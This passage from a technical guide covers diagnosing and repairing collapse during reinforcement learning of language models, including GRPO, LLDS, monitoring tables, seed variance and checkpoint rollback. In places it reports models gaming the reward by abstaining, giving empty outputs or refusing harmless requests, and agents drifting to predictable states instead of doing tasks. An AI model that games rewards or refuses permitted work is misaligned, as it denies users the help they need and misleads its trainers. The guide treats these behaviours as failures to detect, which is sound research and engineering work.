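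$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LLDS}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_a \mathbf{1}\Big[\sum_k d_{a,k} > 0\Big] \sum_k \max(0, d_{a,k}),$$

where the sum covers responses with zero or positive advantage and $N$ is their total number of tokens. The bracket equals 1 if the action as a whole has become less likely and 0 otherwise. If three tokens have $d$ values of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1, the action contributes 0.4 before the division by $N$. The term is zero before the first update on a batch, so it can help only if training makes several updates per batch.

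The effect of this term depends on its weight. Training of the instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter model collapsed near step 200 without the term and near step 220 with a weight of 0.01. With a weight of 0.2, it remained stable to step 500, where the plot ends. The next table gives the average share of exactly correct answers on seven question-answering benchmarks.

| Qwen2.5 model | GRPO, best checkpoint before collapse | GRPO with LLDS |
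|---|---|---|
| 3B, base | 0.312 | 0.360 |
| 3B, instruction-tuned | 0.336 | 0.441 |
| 7B, base | 0.350 | 0.480 |
| 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.396 | 0.483 |

A version that protects the final answer less strongly raised the first model's score to 0.440. The paper reports this as a gain of 45.2%, but its scores give 41%. Deng and colleagues took the plain GRPO scores from an earlier paper, so differences in setup may explain part of the gains. Their stability comparison is more reliable because they ran both versions themselves.

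### What to measure

Before training, the developer should save a fixed set of penalised prompts with their preferred and undesired completions, some held-out prompts with good responses, and some unrelated prompts. In reinforcement learning, the preferred completions can be correct responses sampled from the starting model. The developer then takes all the measurements before the first update and repeats them at regular intervals during training.

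| Measurement | What it reveals | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of preferred and undesired completions, plotted separately | Whether the preferred completion is gaining or both are falling | Whether a fall is only a harmless change of wording |
| Log-probability of held-out good responses | Damage beyond the penalised prompts | The same |
| Entropy | Growing randomness, or samples that are becoming alike | Whether varied text is any good |
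| Gradient norm before clipping | Updates that are exploding or vanishing | Slow decay |
| Coverage of questions the model could answer before training | Abstention that is spreading to easy questions | Wrong answers |
| Share of empty or unreadable outputs | Silence and broken formats | Fluent refusals |
| Sampled text on unrelated prompts | Gibberish, repetition and stock replies | Rare failures |

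The search-agent runs are evidence for tracking log-probabilities, entropy and gradients. No experiment described here tested coverage or empty outputs as early warnings. The advice to check them is inferred from the fact that a model can earn reward by abstaining or producing no output.

Entropy is the hardest of these to interpret. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes a failure in which entropy falls instead of surging. After too much supervised fine-tuning, the model rarely samples a correct solution, so most GRPO groups have no variation in reward and the gradient vanishes instead of exploding. For example, if the model succeeds 2% of the time, 85% of groups of eight contain only failures.

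Two runs with nearly the same entropy can differ in quality. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared two variants of GRPO, one that down-weights successes and one that adds an entropy bonus. At step 105, their entropy was nearly equal (0.742 and 0.758), but the first reached 77.2% accuracy on MATH and the second 75.8%, below plain GRPO's 76.5%. The entropy bonus often produced repetitive text.

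Warnings can come only shortly before a collapse. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents on simulated household tasks with a small extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. The agents began to favour predictable situations and stopped completing tasks. A warning rule based on entropy, prediction accuracy and episode length flagged three new collapses 73, 53 and 13 steps ahead, with at most one false alarm in eleven healthy runs. These collapses were caused by an extra reward rather than a penalty, but the shortest warning suggests measuring at least every ten steps.

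The held-out set must also be large enough. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about training on one or a few GPUs, Verma (2026) reports that a ranking based on 36 examples changed when the evaluation grew to 500. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 examples and 2 with 500.

### One successful run is weak evidence

Yu and colleagues also repeated a run with identical settings. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH with GRPO but divided the advantages of correct solutions by 10, so that penalties dominated. One run stayed fairly stable, but another collapsed after about step 78, and the number of questions for which it found no correct solution eventually peaked above 110.

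Zhu and colleagues had used the same model, the same dataset and the same tenfold reduction without seeing a decline. They calculated advantages differently, which may explain their result, but chance may explain it too. If a recipe collapses in 30% of runs, three runs will all succeed about a third of the time.

Yu and colleagues explain the collapse by showing that a penalised solution can still gain probability. Suppose two of eight sampled solutions are correct. After the reduction, each correct one has an advantage of +0.17 and each wrong one −0.58, so the eight advantages sum to −3.1. If each solution had its own logit, the update would also raise every logit by 3.1 times that solution's probability. A wrong solution that the model produces half the time might appear only twice in this group. Its logit would then change by 2 × (−0.58) + 3.1 × 0.5, or about +0.4.

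On average this doesn't happen, because the solution would appear four times in eight and its logit would fall by about 0.75. A wrong solution gains only when the group contains too few copies of it. This dependence on chance may explain why runs with identical settings diverged.

Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the advantages of correct solutions by the batch's mean reward, so that correct solutions count for more as the model improves. This rule is better suited to preventing a collapse than to stopping one, because it gives correct solutions less weight as the mean reward falls.

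Seeds also differed when Wang trained an 8-billion-parameter model with an extra loss for predicting observations, and early success rates did not predict the final ones. Two of the three seeds ended at zero success, one after reaching 71.9%. The third scored zero in three early evaluations, then recovered and finished at 72.4%.

### A control run without the penalty

To test whether the penalty caused a decline, the developer can start two runs from a checkpoint saved just before the decline, using the same prompts, and switch the penalty off in one. To switch it off, the developer computes advantages from the whole group as usual, then sets the negative ones to zero. This follows Wang and colleagues' split of the loss into positive and negative parts. If correct responses lose probability only in the run with the penalty, the penalty is the likely cause.

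The developer should compare log-probabilities and sampled text as well as checking stability, because a stable run can still produce less varied samples. Zhu and colleagues found that training on successes alone has this effect.

A version that takes less compute needs only one update per question. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) measured how one GRPO update changed the log-probability of correct answers to mathematics problems, with and without the negative advantages. With them, some correct responses gained little probability or lost some, particularly where a wrong response was partly right. But on a few questions, correct responses gained even less without the negative advantages, so the developer should average over many questions.

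### Match the pattern to a response

In the table, "tested" means that an experiment found the response helpful, and "inferred" means that only the mechanism of collapse suggests it would help. Nearly all the experiments applied the response from the start of training, so it is also an inference that a tested response would rescue a run that is already collapsing.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Confirming test | First response | Basis |
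|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses lose probability while reward rises | Penalties on steps shared with wrong attempts | One update with and without negative advantages | Add LLDS, or lower the negative weight | LLDS tested; lower weight inferred |
| Unsolved questions increase suddenly when penalties dominate | Too little weight on successes | Control run without the penalty | Lower the negative weight | Tested with old samples (AsymRE); otherwise inferred |
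| Trouble grows with the age of the samples | Penalties on responses the model no longer gives | Short run on fresh samples only | Drop old samples or taper their penalties | Tested |
| Undesired completions disappear, but fluent wrong answers replace them | No substitute target | Sample replies to the penalised prompts | Add a corrected completion as the target | Inferred for a run in progress |
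| Preferred and undesired completions both become less likely under DPO | Likelihood displacement | Check whether the replies that gained are worse | Add a supervised term | Tested on refusals |
| Coverage falls on easy questions while reward rises | Answering loses reward on average | Force answers and average their rewards | Change the abstention reward, or remove the option to abstain during training | Both tested |
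| Empty outputs or refusals of harmless requests increase | Non-answers earn too much | Score an empty output and a stock refusal | Reward non-answers only where they are right | Tested for refusals; partly for silence |
| Entropy and gradient both approach zero | Too few groups with mixed rewards | Count those groups | Use easier prompts or an earlier checkpoint | Inferred |
| Success stays at zero, or all text is gibberish | The collapse is complete | Repeat the evaluation with more samples | Return to a checkpoint and remove the cause | Inferred; several late repairs failed |

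Some alarms are unrelated to penalties. Verma describes runs whose training reward rose while held-out scores fell because the training and evaluation code formatted prompts differently. A high rate of format errors in evaluation but none in training points to this cause, and using the same formatting code for both fixes it.

### Return to a checkpoint early enough

Waiting for a collapsed model to recover is rarely a good plan, although Che and colleagues' larger model eventually recovered. Wang continued one collapsed run for 120 steps, gradually removed the harmful reward in another, and switched off the normalisation that had amplified that reward in a third. None of the three runs recovered. Entropy rose again after the collapse, so a normal entropy reading at that stage did not indicate recovery. But when Wang removed the reward early, while performance was still improving, the agent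 finished with 40.1% success.

The best checkpoint is therefore one saved before the preferred completions began to lose probability, which may not be the one with the highest reward. In the search-agent run, the reward was still rising at step 120, about 60 steps after the decline began. Verma advises keeping only two checkpoints on the training machine, so that the disk doesn't fill up, and copying them to separate storage. If the software saves every 20 steps, two checkpoints reach back at most 40 steps, so the developer would need an older copy from separate storage.
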